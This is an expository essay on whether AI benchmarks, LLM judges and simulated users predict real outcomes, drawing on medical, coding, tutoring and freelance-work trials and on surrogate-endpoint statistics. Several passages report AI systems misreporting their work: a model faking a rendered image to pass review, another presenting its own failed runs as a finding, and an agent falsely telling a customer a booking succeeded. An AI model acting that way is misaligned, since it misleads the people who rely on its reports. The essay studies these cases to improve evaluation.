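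In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave medical scenarios to 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants listed the conditions they suspected and chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Doctors had set the correct answers for all ten scenarios. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

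When the models received the full text of a scenario, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high as those of the people using a model. If a third of the people using a model named a relevant condition, about 47% of the control group did.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Control |
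|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | – |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% | – |
| Relevant conditions in the user's final answer (average, 95% interval) | 0.42–0.54 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.34–0.43 | 0.55–0.67 |

The first loss came from missing information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, and in 16 the user's first message gave the model only part of the information it needed. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. Doctors ask questions because patients often don't know which symptoms matter, but these models had to work largely with what people chose to tell them.

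The second loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. Relevant conditions appeared in about half as many final answers as conversations. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Users listed an average of 1.33 in their final answers, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they did little better than if they had picked at random from the models' suggestions.

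The models also made mistakes of their own. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Command R+ scored lowest when tested without users but mentioned a relevant condition most often in conversation, and its users then named the fewest relevant conditions. The differences in conversation are within the margin of error, so they don't prove that the models' order reversed. But a hospital that chose a model by its score alone would have had little reason to expect the best results for patients. The researchers also tested the models on 236 licensing-exam questions about the same conditions, and the scores were largely unrelated to how well users did. In several cases a model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly while fewer than 20% of its users gave the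 right answer. Simulated patients did not predict the human results either.

The gap was smaller for the choice of action, which matters more to a patient than the name of the condition. The models alone chose correctly in 56.3% of cases. Their users did so in fewer than 44.2%, which was not significantly different from the control group. Users who received and followed the models' best advice would still often have chosen wrongly, so the 94.9% figure overstates how ready the models were for patients.

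The participants were not ill, which limits what the trial can show. Someone with a real headache might describe it more fully than someone who has only read about it, or might be too frightened to describe it well. The models also date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether users would benefit.

### Clinicians and their patients

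Trained users might make better use of a model. Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years of training and a one-year internship treat most patients. Its tool, AI Consult, sends an officer's notes to GPT-4o at set points in a visit and displays a green, yellow or red warning.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision-support tool. The team came mainly from Penda and OpenAI. Independent physicians reviewed the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when clinicians had the tool. That is one fewer visit with a diagnostic error for every 18 visits, and one fewer with a treatment error for every 14. In follow-up calls, however, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group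 said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

The error rate is a proxy, because the physicians judged the visits from written records. A red warning could prompt a clinician to write down a question they had already asked, which would improve the record without improving the care. This seems most likely in history-taking, where errors fell the most, by 32%. The tool would have looked even better with an LLM as the judge. GPT-4.1's reviews of the visits showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' reviews.

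A later trial used patients' health as its main outcome. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, which used a May 2025 version of GPT-4o. The analysis covered 9,347 patients the officers saw between April and July 2025.

The tool again improved the records. The odds that experts considered the written treatment plan appropriate were 1.71 times as high with the tool as without it. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a 95% interval from 45% lower to 8% higher.

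The direction changed because the two groups of patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, 329 of 353 patients saw an officer who had the tool, while at another only 90 of 675 did. If some clinics see sicker patients, the raw percentages partly reflect differences between clinics.

The tool may still affect patient outcomes despite this result. About 98% of patients in each group recovered without a treatment failure, so the tool had few failures to prevent. Detecting a fall in the failure rate from 2.0% to 1.5% with 80% probability would take roughly 10,800 patients in each group, and more after accounting for patients who share a clinician. The trial had about 4,700, so it could have missed a modest benefit even if treatment failure was the right outcome to measure.

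The researchers also found no clear difference in two measures closer to the treatment, the correct use of antibiotics for fever and the treatment of high blood pressure, though each comparison included only a few hundred relevant patients. Spending on antibiotics fell by $0.15 per patient, while running the model cost $0.04.

The effect may have been weak partly because clinicians often didn't follow the tool's advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed it completely in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the clinician's decision about the advice unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

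### Programmers who felt faster

METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, has run two randomized trials with experienced open-source developers (METR, 2026). In the first, from February to June 2025, sixteen developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer.

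The developers nevertheless believed that AI had made them 20% faster (Dubach, 2026). A company relying on a staff survey would have recorded a gain in speed where the trial measured a loss. Like thumbs-up ratings, developers' impressions are proxies, because people can judge how the work felt more easily than how long it would have taken without AI.

The second trial began in August 2025, with newer tools. Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for ten developers from the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for 47 new developers (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include a possible slowdown, but METR thinks the true saving is probably larger than these estimates.

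Developers had become reluctant to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks from the trial because they might have to do them by hand. This can make the measured time saving too small. Suppose AI halves the time for 40 of 100 equally long tasks and makes no difference to the other 60. The true saving is 20%. If the developers withhold 20 of the tasks that AI speeds up, the measured saving on the remaining 80 is only 12.5%.

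Other changes add to the uncertainty. Pay had fallen from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged people from accepting slow tasks. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. If people abandon their slowest tasks only when they can't use AI, the remaining AI-free tasks look quicker and the tools look less useful. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once and had trouble telling how long each task took.

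*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This fits METR's explanation, because developers would be most likely to withhold those tasks. It also suggests that developers can partly predict where AI helps, even if their impressions of its overall effect can be badly wrong.

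The two trials are consistent with better tools bringing larger benefits, but they can't establish it. Only ten of the original developers returned, and they had more experience with AI by then. Employers also care about more than time, and some developers said the quality of their code depended on whether they could use AI. METR calls its latest central estimate "likely a bad proxy for the real productivity impact".

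### Two trials of AI tutors

Two trials published in 2026 measured what students learned, and the estimated gain was much larger in one than in the other:

| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee |
|---|---|---|
| How students used the tutor | In half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks, led by teachers | When they chose to, in daily remedial sessions over two school years |
| Comparison group | Classrooms without the tutor | Usual remedial teaching, often with other software |
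| Effect in standard deviations | +0.26 on a mathematics test | +0.06 to +0.08 a year on a mathematics test |

The larger estimate, 0.26 standard deviations, comes from Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), a trial of Gemini's Guided Learning tutor with 1,763 students in 48 classrooms. The p-value of 0.029 implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be close to the one in Tennessee. Google's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* describes the gain as 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. The gain sounds larger in years because this conversion implies that students there normally gain only about 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations a year.

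In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied Khanmigo, the AI tutor on the practice website Khan Academy. Khanmigo asks guiding questions instead of giving answers. In 18 middle schools, the researchers randomly chose which grades would use the site with the tutor during remedial sessions. Students in the chosen grades practiced about 30 minutes more a week on the site, and their scores rose about as much as one would expect from that extra practice without an AI tutor.

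Students in the trial made little use of Khanmigo. Although 96% tried it in some way, the median student wrote to it on only a third of the days they practiced, and in 17% of the exercise sessions where they made a mistake. Most messages were short answers to its questions or clicks on suggested prompts, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The trial therefore provides little evidence about how well Khanmigo teaches students who do use it. It also can't isolate Khanmigo's effect, because the treated students got a different practice program as well.

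AI help can also harm learning, perhaps because students let it do work they would have learned from. Oreopoulos and Low cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams without it. A version that gave only tutoring-style guidance avoided the harm. A team that used solved problems as its only proxy for learning would have preferred the version that taught less. Oreopoulos and Low also ran a small experiment in one class, where AI help made students more accurate on the next question but had only a small, uncertain effect on a test a week later.

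The most obvious difference between the Sierra Leone and Tennessee trials is that teachers in Sierra Leone built the tool into lessons. There, 69% of students engaged with it, more than the researchers had expected. Students in Tennessee had to attend the sessions but could choose whether to ask for help. The difference in comparison groups may matter as much, because many control students in Tennessee already had other practice software. Neither trial varied these conditions one at a time, but the results suggest that much depends on how a school uses a tutor. They don't show whether a better model would teach more, because neither trial compared a higher-scoring tutor with a lower-scoring one.

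### Paid and professional work

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring whether a better model produces something people would pay for. AI agents receive the client's instructions and files for real freelance projects, such as a ring design or an animated advertisement. Human evaluators compare each result with the work of a paid professional. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

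This rate rose from 2.5% for the best agent when the index appeared to 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 less than a year later, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Better models therefore got better results on a measure much closer to the outcome than an exam score.

Changes to the test setup also contributed to the improvement. For the newer tests, the Center for AI Safety gave agents up to 24 hours per project and added a second agent to criticize the first one's work. It also gave Fable 5 a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others. These changes make it harder to credit the model alone, but they matter less to a client, who gets a better product either way.

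Even this index doesn't measure outcomes for users. Evaluators judge whether a client would accept an advertisement, for example, but nobody checks whether it brings in customers. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on such benchmarks to correlate with real usefulness, but warn that the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for high scores to mean that AI can do a whole job.

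Replacing the human evaluators would have made the index much less accurate. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and set its threshold so that it passed about 3% of earlier models' work, as people had. On newer models, it was far too generous:

| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a finished bathroom, while its actual 3D model was crude. A judge could notice this only by opening and inspecting the 3D file, which the automated judge could not do reliably. The automated judge's ranking of the AI models was still close to the human ranking (a correlation of 0.90). A team could use such a judge to choose between AI models, but not to decide whether their work is good enough to sell.

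Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on tasks that its own staff do, such as planning research and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. They also scored close together, at 164 and 166, on the group's benchmark index, which combines many tests (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). In this case, the index was a good guide to how the two models compared on real work.

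Models with similar index scores can differ in how well they do real work. In Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the two newest models roughly tied on the index, but GPT-6.2 Astra met 65% of the requirements and Fable 5.2 met 82%. None of the six models tested reached the standard that Epoch expects of employees.

Two models can tie on a combined index because their strengths cancel out. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering. An employer can't tell from a single number whether a model has the skills its work requires. The 17-point gap might also differ at another organization, since one group both wrote the tasks and graded the results.

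A high average can coexist with no acceptable work at all. Suppose a task has ten requirements, a model meets each with probability p, and the successes are independent. The chance that it meets all ten is

$$P(\text{acceptable}) = p^{10}$$

which is about 1% for p = 0.65, 14% for p = 0.82 and 60% for p = 0.95. The benefit to someone who needs finished work therefore stays near zero for a long time and then rises quickly. Real mistakes are not independent, and some requirements are much harder than others, so the numbers are only illustrative. But the pattern may be part of the reason that the Remote Labor Index rose so fast after starting near zero.

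Hong and colleagues give examples of results that an average score can hide. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with too low a limit on response length, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A manager who trusted the report would have drawn the wrong conclusion, however many other requirements the report met. Fable 5.1 usually succeeded on its first attempt at a simpler task, making a basic chart. Epoch removed that task from the test and now partly automates it in its daily work, so in that case a better score did save the staff some effort.

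### What happens between the system and the user

Scores were a better guide to how much systems helped in paid work, partly because the AI received complete instructions and delivered the finished product itself. A patient or student has to supply information, understand the reply and act on it, and ordinary tests of a model leave this out. The medical models were tested on full scenarios, so their scores did not reflect whether they would ask about a missing symptom. A better test for such systems would start from the incomplete messages that people write.

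Making a tool easier to reach doesn't guarantee that people will use it. An earlier version of Penda's tool required clinicians to press a button, and they used it in about 60% of visits. The later version checks every visit automatically and interrupts when it finds a serious problem. In January 2026, Khan Academy made Khanmigo's chat window open by default, but Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students wrote to it. This may be because students still had to ask for help, whereas Penda's warnings already contain advice. Students have made little use of at least one other AI tutoring program too. LA School Report describes one that they used for about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, although they were supposed to complete two 30-minute sessions.

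The router company's test questions may have the same gap as the medical scenarios. An engineer who writes one will include the router's model number and which lights are flashing, while a customer may write only "internet not working". A more capable model would then score higher on the test but still have to guess with real customers. The company might help more customers by keeping its current model and having it ask which router they own.

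## How can one test whether a metric still tracks the outcome?

The best test is to give a random group of users a changed system and check whether changes that raise the metric also improve the outcome. Knowing that high-scoring answers usually solve more problems isn't enough, because a new version can raise the scores and still solve fewer. Medical researchers know this danger well because they often judge a treatment by a surrogate endpoint, a measure such as tumour size that stands in for survival.

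### Fewer irregular heartbeats, more deaths

After a heart attack, patients with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these beats, so doctors expected them to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this on patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress. According to Journal Watch, 63 of the 755 patients taking one of the drugs had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo. The death rate was more than twice as high with the drugs, even though they reduced the extra beats that doctors had used as a surrogate for the risk of death.

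The surrogate, suppression of extra heartbeats, still predicted survival. Across CAST and its successor, patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress had about 40% fewer arrhythmic deaths and cardiac arrests than the others. Their hearts were probably healthier to begin with, and suppressing the beats with a drug did not improve the health of the heart.

Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. As *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* defines it, a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. The router company could run into the same paradox with an LLM judge that passes or fails each answer:

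| | Old assistant | New assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that the judge passes | 60% | 80% |
| Problems solved when the judge passes the answer | 70% | 60% |
| Problems solved when the judge fails the answer | 40% | 30% |
| Problems solved overall | 58% | 54% |

With either assistant, answers that pass solve the problem 30 percentage points more often than answers that fail. A team that checked only this difference would miss that the new assistant solves fewer problems.

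The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict standard in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). A valid surrogate must predict the outcome and capture the treatment's whole effect on it. Treated and untreated patients with the same surrogate value should then do equally well. To meet this standard, the two middle rows of the table would have to be the same for both assistants, and the new assistant would then solve 64% of problems.

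Few measures can meet this standard. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it very high and probably unrealistic, and the trial-reporting guidance SPIRIT-Surrogate describes it as of limited use in practice. The standard still suggests a useful check. A team can follow up with customers of both versions and compare how often answers with the same score solved the problem. If the new version's answers solve fewer problems at every score, the judge's score doesn't capture something that the change made worse.

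### What past experiments can show

A company that has run randomized experiments can look back at which changes moved the metric and which moved the outcome. Suppose the router company has followed up customers in four experiments:

| Change | Effect on the judge's pass rate (points) | Effect on problems solved (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected help pages | +3 | +4 |
| Clearer order of steps | +2 | +3 |
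| Warmer tone | +6 | −1 |
| Asking for the router model first | −4 | +5 |

The judge seems to be a reasonable guide to the effects of changing the instructions, but not to the effects of changing the tone or asking clarifying questions. The company would need large experiments to be confident of this. If the assistant solves 60% of problems, detecting a rise to 63% with 80% probability takes about 4,100 follow-ups in each group. Detecting a rise to 70% takes about 350.

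Online platforms have more experience with this problem. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. The experts largely agreed that a change's short-run and long-run effects rarely have opposite signs, but they named changes to content quality as one exception. Facebook, for example, removed some quality signals from its ranking for a random group of users. These users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years.

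This agreement offers limited reassurance to a team that uses an LLM judge, because the platforms mostly compared early and late values of similar business metrics, such as the number of daily users. Early activity may predict later activity well even if neither shows whether people benefited.

Netflix's results show how much such a comparison can depend on the measure of success. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) predicted 63-day results from the first 14 days. They report that the predictions and the actual results led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. But most changes had no detectable effect, which made agreement easy to reach. About 79% of the 63-day results and 86.5% of the predictions were not significant, and unrelated results with those rates would agree at least 68% of the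 time. These rates also imply disagreement in at least 7.5% of cases, so the 95% must be slightly too high. Agreement was also easier to reach because the 63-day average includes the first 14 days.

The figures for launch decisions are more informative. Of the changes that would have been launched based on the 14-day predictions, 79% had a significant benefit at 63 days, and none turned out to be significantly harmful. These launches would have included 65% of all the changes that had a significant benefit at 63 days.

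Chance can also make a metric seem to track the outcome better than it does. Suppose a company runs many experiments in which both groups get identical assistants. In some of them, the "new" group will happen to include more customers with easy problems, so it will have both higher scores and more solved problems. A plot of the outcome effects against the metric effects would then slope upward, even though there were no real effects. Sigerson and colleagues describe a remedy called experiment splitting. The analyst randomly divides each experiment's users in half, then estimates the effect on the metric from one half and the effect on the outcome from the other. This makes the errors in the two estimates independent, which removes the false slope.

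Past experiments are a guide only to changes similar to the ones they tested. In a hypothetical example from one workshop participant, past experiments link activity at 7 days to activity at 60 days, and a team then tries to raise the 7-day figure by notifying users every 7 days. The link might not hold for activity prompted by notifications. Evidence on outcomes is also limited to cases similar to those studied. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors extended CAST's findings to forms of heart disease that the trial had not studied.

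### Predicting the outcome from several metrics

When outcomes take years, a team may want to estimate them from several early measures. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine these measures according to how well they predict the outcome in older data. Let Y be the outcome, S the early measures and X what the team knew about each person beforehand. The surrogate index is the expected outcome given S and X:

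$$\mu(s,x) = E[Y \mid S=s,\, X=x]$$

The team calculates the index for everyone in a new experiment and compares the groups' averages. Suppose that in the router company's older data, a pass from the judge adds 20 percentage points to the chance of a solved problem, and two days without a repeat contact add 30. If a new assistant raises the pass rate by 10 points and the share of customers without a repeat contact by 4, the predicted gain in the share of problems solved is 0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 4, or 3.2 points.

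The prediction is valid under three assumptions. Unconfoundedness requires that the two groups in the experiment differ only by chance or in ways that X captures. Random assignment ensures this. Surrogacy is Prentice's condition that the change affects the outcome only through the early measures. Comparability requires that people with the same S and X have the same expected outcome in the old data and in the experiment.

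Athey and colleagues use online advertising to illustrate the danger. If past advertisements were informative, people who clicked were more likely to buy. A clickbait advertisement gets more clicks without making anyone more interested in the product, so an index that relies on clicks predicts too many sales. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website to the index reduces the error. The router company could similarly use repeat contacts alongside the judge's score, since an answer that only sounds helpful is less likely to reduce them.

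However, adding measures does not prove that the assumptions hold. Athey and colleagues show that the assumptions cannot be tested with the data the method uses, because nobody in the experiment has a recorded outcome. In the example with two assistants, an index based on the old assistant's results would predict a gain of 6 points, when the true effect is a loss of 4. Only follow-ups with the new assistant's customers would reveal the error.

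The method has worked well in some tests. Athey and colleagues set aside the long-term results from Riverside, one of four California sites in a job-training experiment. Using data from the other three sites and Riverside's first six quarters, they predicted the program's effect on employment in Riverside over nine years. The prediction was close to the measured effect, and its standard error was 35% smaller. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), the revenue effects estimated with an index matched the actual 18-month effects, whereas optimizing early revenue directly did not detectably beat the existing policy.

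A smaller standard error can give false confidence, because it does not include errors from a failed assumption. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, in which methods relying on non-experimental data often gave biased estimates, sometimes with the wrong sign. They advise running at least a few long experiments to check an index. The router company can do this more easily than a social network, because it can find out within days whether a connection works.

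### Correcting a judge with follow-ups

A company may also want to know how many problems its current assistant solves. It could let a judge read every conversation, which is cheap but biased, or phone customers, which is more accurate but expensive. Prediction-powered inference combines the two. The company calculates the judge's pass rate on a large sample, measures how much the judge overstates success in a small sample with known outcomes, and subtracts the difference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the estimate as

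$$\hat\theta = \hat p - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat Y_j - Y_j)$$

Here p̂ is the judge's pass rate on the large sample and m is the number of follow-ups. For each follow-up, Ŷ is 1 if the judge passed the conversation and Y is 1 if the customer's problem was resolved.

Suppose the judge passes 82% of 10,000 conversations. The company also follows up a separate random sample of 400 and finds:

| | Problem resolved | Problem unresolved |
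|---|---|---|
| Judge passes the conversation | 60% | 22% |
| Judge fails the conversation | 4% | 14% |

The judge overstates the resolution rate by 22 − 4 = 18 points, so the corrected rate is 82 − 18 = 64%. The variance of this estimate has one part from each sample:

$$\frac{0.82 \times 0.18}{10{,}000} + \frac{0.22 + 0.04 - 0.18^2}{400} \approx 0.00058$$

The standard error is the square root of this, about 2.4 points, which gives a 95% margin of about 4.7 points either way. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 400 follow-ups, so having the judge read another 100,000 conversations would hardly narrow the margin.

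The judge's 10,000 verdicts add no precision. The follow-up calls alone give an estimate that 64% of problems were resolved, with the same margin of 4.7 points. The correction removes the judge's bias, but the judge is too inaccurate for its verdicts to narrow that margin.

A refined method, PPI++, does somewhat better. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as adjusting how much the predictions contribute. With a weight of about one half on the judge's verdicts, the margin falls to 4.3 points. The company would need about 476 follow-ups to get the same margin without a judge, so the judge's 10,000 verdicts replace roughly 76 phone calls, and a more accurate judge would replace more.

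The margin covers only chance, so the estimate can still be biased if customers who answer the phone differ from those who don't. Suppose the company called 800 customers to reach its 400, and only 50% of those who didn't answer had their problem resolved. The rate for all 800 would be 57%, below the calculated interval of 59% to 69%.

The correction also applies only to the version of the assistant that the customers used. The judge might overstate a new version's success by 25 points instead of 18, and a seven-point rise in the pass rate would then reflect no improvement. To compare the versions, the company has to follow up with customers who used each one.

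### Agreement and false passes

In the same example, 36 of every 100 conversations end without a solution, and the judge passes 22 of those 36. Its false-pass rate is therefore 61%, so it misses most of the failures the company wants to find, even though its verdict matches the outcome in 74% of all conversations.

Agreement also depends on how common success is. If the assistant improved until it solved 90% of problems, and the judge stayed as accurate on solved and unsolved cases as before, agreement would rise to 88%. The judge would be no better at finding failures, and a rule that passed every conversation would agree with the outcome 90% of the time. (Agreement with people's ratings can mislead in the same way, as the 21-judge study showed, and people may themselves approve answers that don't work.)

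In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) argue that the false-pass rate matters more than agreement. They tested judges on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer requests to shops and airlines. In one conversation, the booking tool reported that the payment amount did not add up, but the agent told the customer that the flight was booked. A judge using generic criteria passed the conversation.

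Their method rewrites the judge's criteria using known outcomes. The judge scores a set of labelled conversations, and a language model reads the ones it got wrong and proposes new criteria. The researchers keep the criteria that agree best with the outcomes of other conversations, then test them on 62 new ones:

| Judge | Failures passed (of 52) | Successes recognized (of 10) | Agreement with outcomes |
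|---|---|---|---|
| Generic criteria | 9 | 2 | 72.6% |
| Rewritten criteria | 6 | 2 | 77.4% |
| Fail every conversation | 0 | 0 | 83.9% |

False passes fell from nine to six, a reduction of one third, though Quinn and colleagues describe this as roughly half as many. The drop is only three conversations, and the difference in agreement between the two judges could be due to chance. On a second benchmark, the rewritten criteria passed 22 of 47 failures, and the generic ones passed 23.

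The table also shows why a low false-pass rate isn't enough. A rule that fails everything has no false passes and the highest agreement, but a team can't use it to find out which agent is better. Both judges wrongly failed eight of the ten successes. Quinn and colleagues consider such mistakes minor because they only lead to a retry, but a team that compares versions with this judge could reject one that works. The team should report the false-pass rate together with the share of successes that the judge passes. The experiment used a model with seven billion parameters as both agent and judge, so a stronger judge might do much better.

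### Simulated users

τ-bench also avoids the cost of finding real customers. A language model plays the customer, with instructions such as which items to return. At the end, a program checks whether the database is in the one correct state and whether the agent gave the customer all the required information. A successor, τ²-bench, also lets the simulated user act on the shared environment, according to *UserProxyBench* (2026). This would suit the router company, whose customers have to press the buttons themselves.

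Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customers in all 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with some.

Simulated customers were easier to help than real ones. Only 1% of the GPT-4o simulator's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%. Simulators also tended to give the agent more details at once. A person might ask for help with a return and give only a first name, while a simulator would also give an email address, an order number and a date. A simulated customer with a router problem would probably name the router's model at once, as an engineer would in a test question.

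More capable models were not reliably more realistic. Zhou and colleagues also tried instructing GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people in their study. Some of its behaviors became more realistic, but its overall realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. The experiment used only 50 tasks, and better instructions might work.

Results also depend on which model simulates the user. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that simulated the customer. The agent's success rate on retail tasks was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A team that upgraded its simulator and its agent at the same time could easily mistake the simulator's effect for an improvement in the agent.

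Seshadri and colleagues also recruited people in four countries for 18 of the tasks. On tasks where the agent had succeeded in 60% of simulated conversations, it succeeded in 39% of those with US participants. It also succeeded in 31% on tasks where it had always failed in simulation. Chance may explain part of this second gap, because the researchers chose tasks that the agent had failed in all five simulated runs, and it would have succeeded on some of them in further runs.

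The simulator was also less accurate for some groups than for others. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, and its results with simulated users were further from its results with the second group. A company that tested only with simulators would not have seen this difference.

Neither the database check nor human judgment is a fully reliable record of the outcome. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. They therefore approved failed conversations about as often as passed ones. The check may reject a reasonable solution that differs from the expected one, and it cannot show whether an agent was unpleasant to deal with. But the participants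 were playing a role and did not need the bookings, so they may have believed an agent that falsely reported one.

Simulated users are still useful for finding obvious faults and comparing many versions cheaply. Zhou and colleagues recommend having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks and checking whether the agents rank in the same order. For the router company, even a perfect simulator would leave a gap between the metric and the outcome, because no database records whether a customer's internet works.

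### How often to repeat the test

A team should repeat the test whenever it changes what the metric measures or how the metric works, for example by switching to a new language model or judge, or by trying a new kind of change, such as a different tone. Each repeat needs fresh follow-ups. Old answers with known outcomes cannot replace them because, by the theorem about fixed test sets, a team can't use those answers to determine what a newly trained model will write.

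Many small changes can add up to a large one, so the team also needs to test on a regular schedule. In the earlier example of weekly selection for a score that rewards length, outcomes improved for about 12 weeks, then declined until the whole gain had disappeared by about six months. After one month, the metric would still have appeared to track outcomes, and a team that tested only once a year would have found the problem months after the gain was gone. A team that selects among more versions each week has to test more often, because it moves faster toward answers that nobody has checked.

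The size of each sample limits how quickly a team can notice a problem. About 144 of the router company's 400 follow-ups concern unresolved problems, so the estimated false-pass rate of 61% has a margin of error of about 8 points. A second sample of the same size would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of about 15 points. To notice smaller changes, the company could follow up with a few customers every day and combine the results over several months, as long as it records which version each customer used.

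Each round needs new customers, because if the team keeps adjusting the judge until it agrees with the same 400 outcomes, it will partly fit the judge to chance features of that sample, and agreement will overstate how well the judge works on new conversations. The company can also keep a small random group of customers on an older version for several months. If the judge's pass rate is 15 points higher for the newest version but both groups solve the same share of their problems, the team knows that its recent gains were only in the metric.

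## How should system-level and user-level checks be combined?

Teams should use user-level checks to decide whether a change helped, because a metric that tracked the outcome for one version may not track it for the next. But user-level checks are slow, and users can't report errors they don't notice. Teams also need quicker system-level checks to catch known errors before release and to find the cause when something goes wrong.

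### What each level misses

A system-level check can pass an answer that is sound but useless to the person who asked. Suppose the router company's assistant tells a customer with no internet connection to download the latest software. The instructions are accurate, suit the customer's router and cite the right page, but the customer cannot download anything.

In a pilot evaluation, NIST (2025), the US standards agency, tested chat applications with fixed prompts, deliberate attacks and ordinary users. It converted the results into risk scores from 0 to 10, with 10 the riskiest. One application had to discuss television series without revealing spoilers. Its risk score was a fairly low 2.29 when annotators reviewed its answers to the fixed prompts. In the users' questionnaires, it scored 0 for revealing spoilers but 5.00 for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction.

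The disagreement went the other way for a meal planner, which annotators scored 6.30 and users scored 2.03. Part of that gap may come from differences in the conversations, since the users typed their own requests. When annotators reviewed the users' conversations, they gave a score of 3.56, closer to the users' score but still higher.

Users are especially likely to miss a wrong citation. *Search Arena* (2025) analyzed which answers people preferred from language models that search the web. People favored answers with more supporting citations (coefficient 0.29), but favored answers with more irrelevant citations almost as strongly (0.27). Contradicting citations had no significant effect. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) finds that 30.6% of the citations it examined distort their sources. It also points out that when an answer faithfully reports an unsuitable source, the reader sees nothing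 wrong.

Even a follow-up on whether a customer's problem was solved can miss a wrong citation. Two routers may share the same reset step, so a customer who reads the page for the wrong router can still get back online. But the same mistake will give the wrong instructions to a customer whose problem needs a step that differs between the two.

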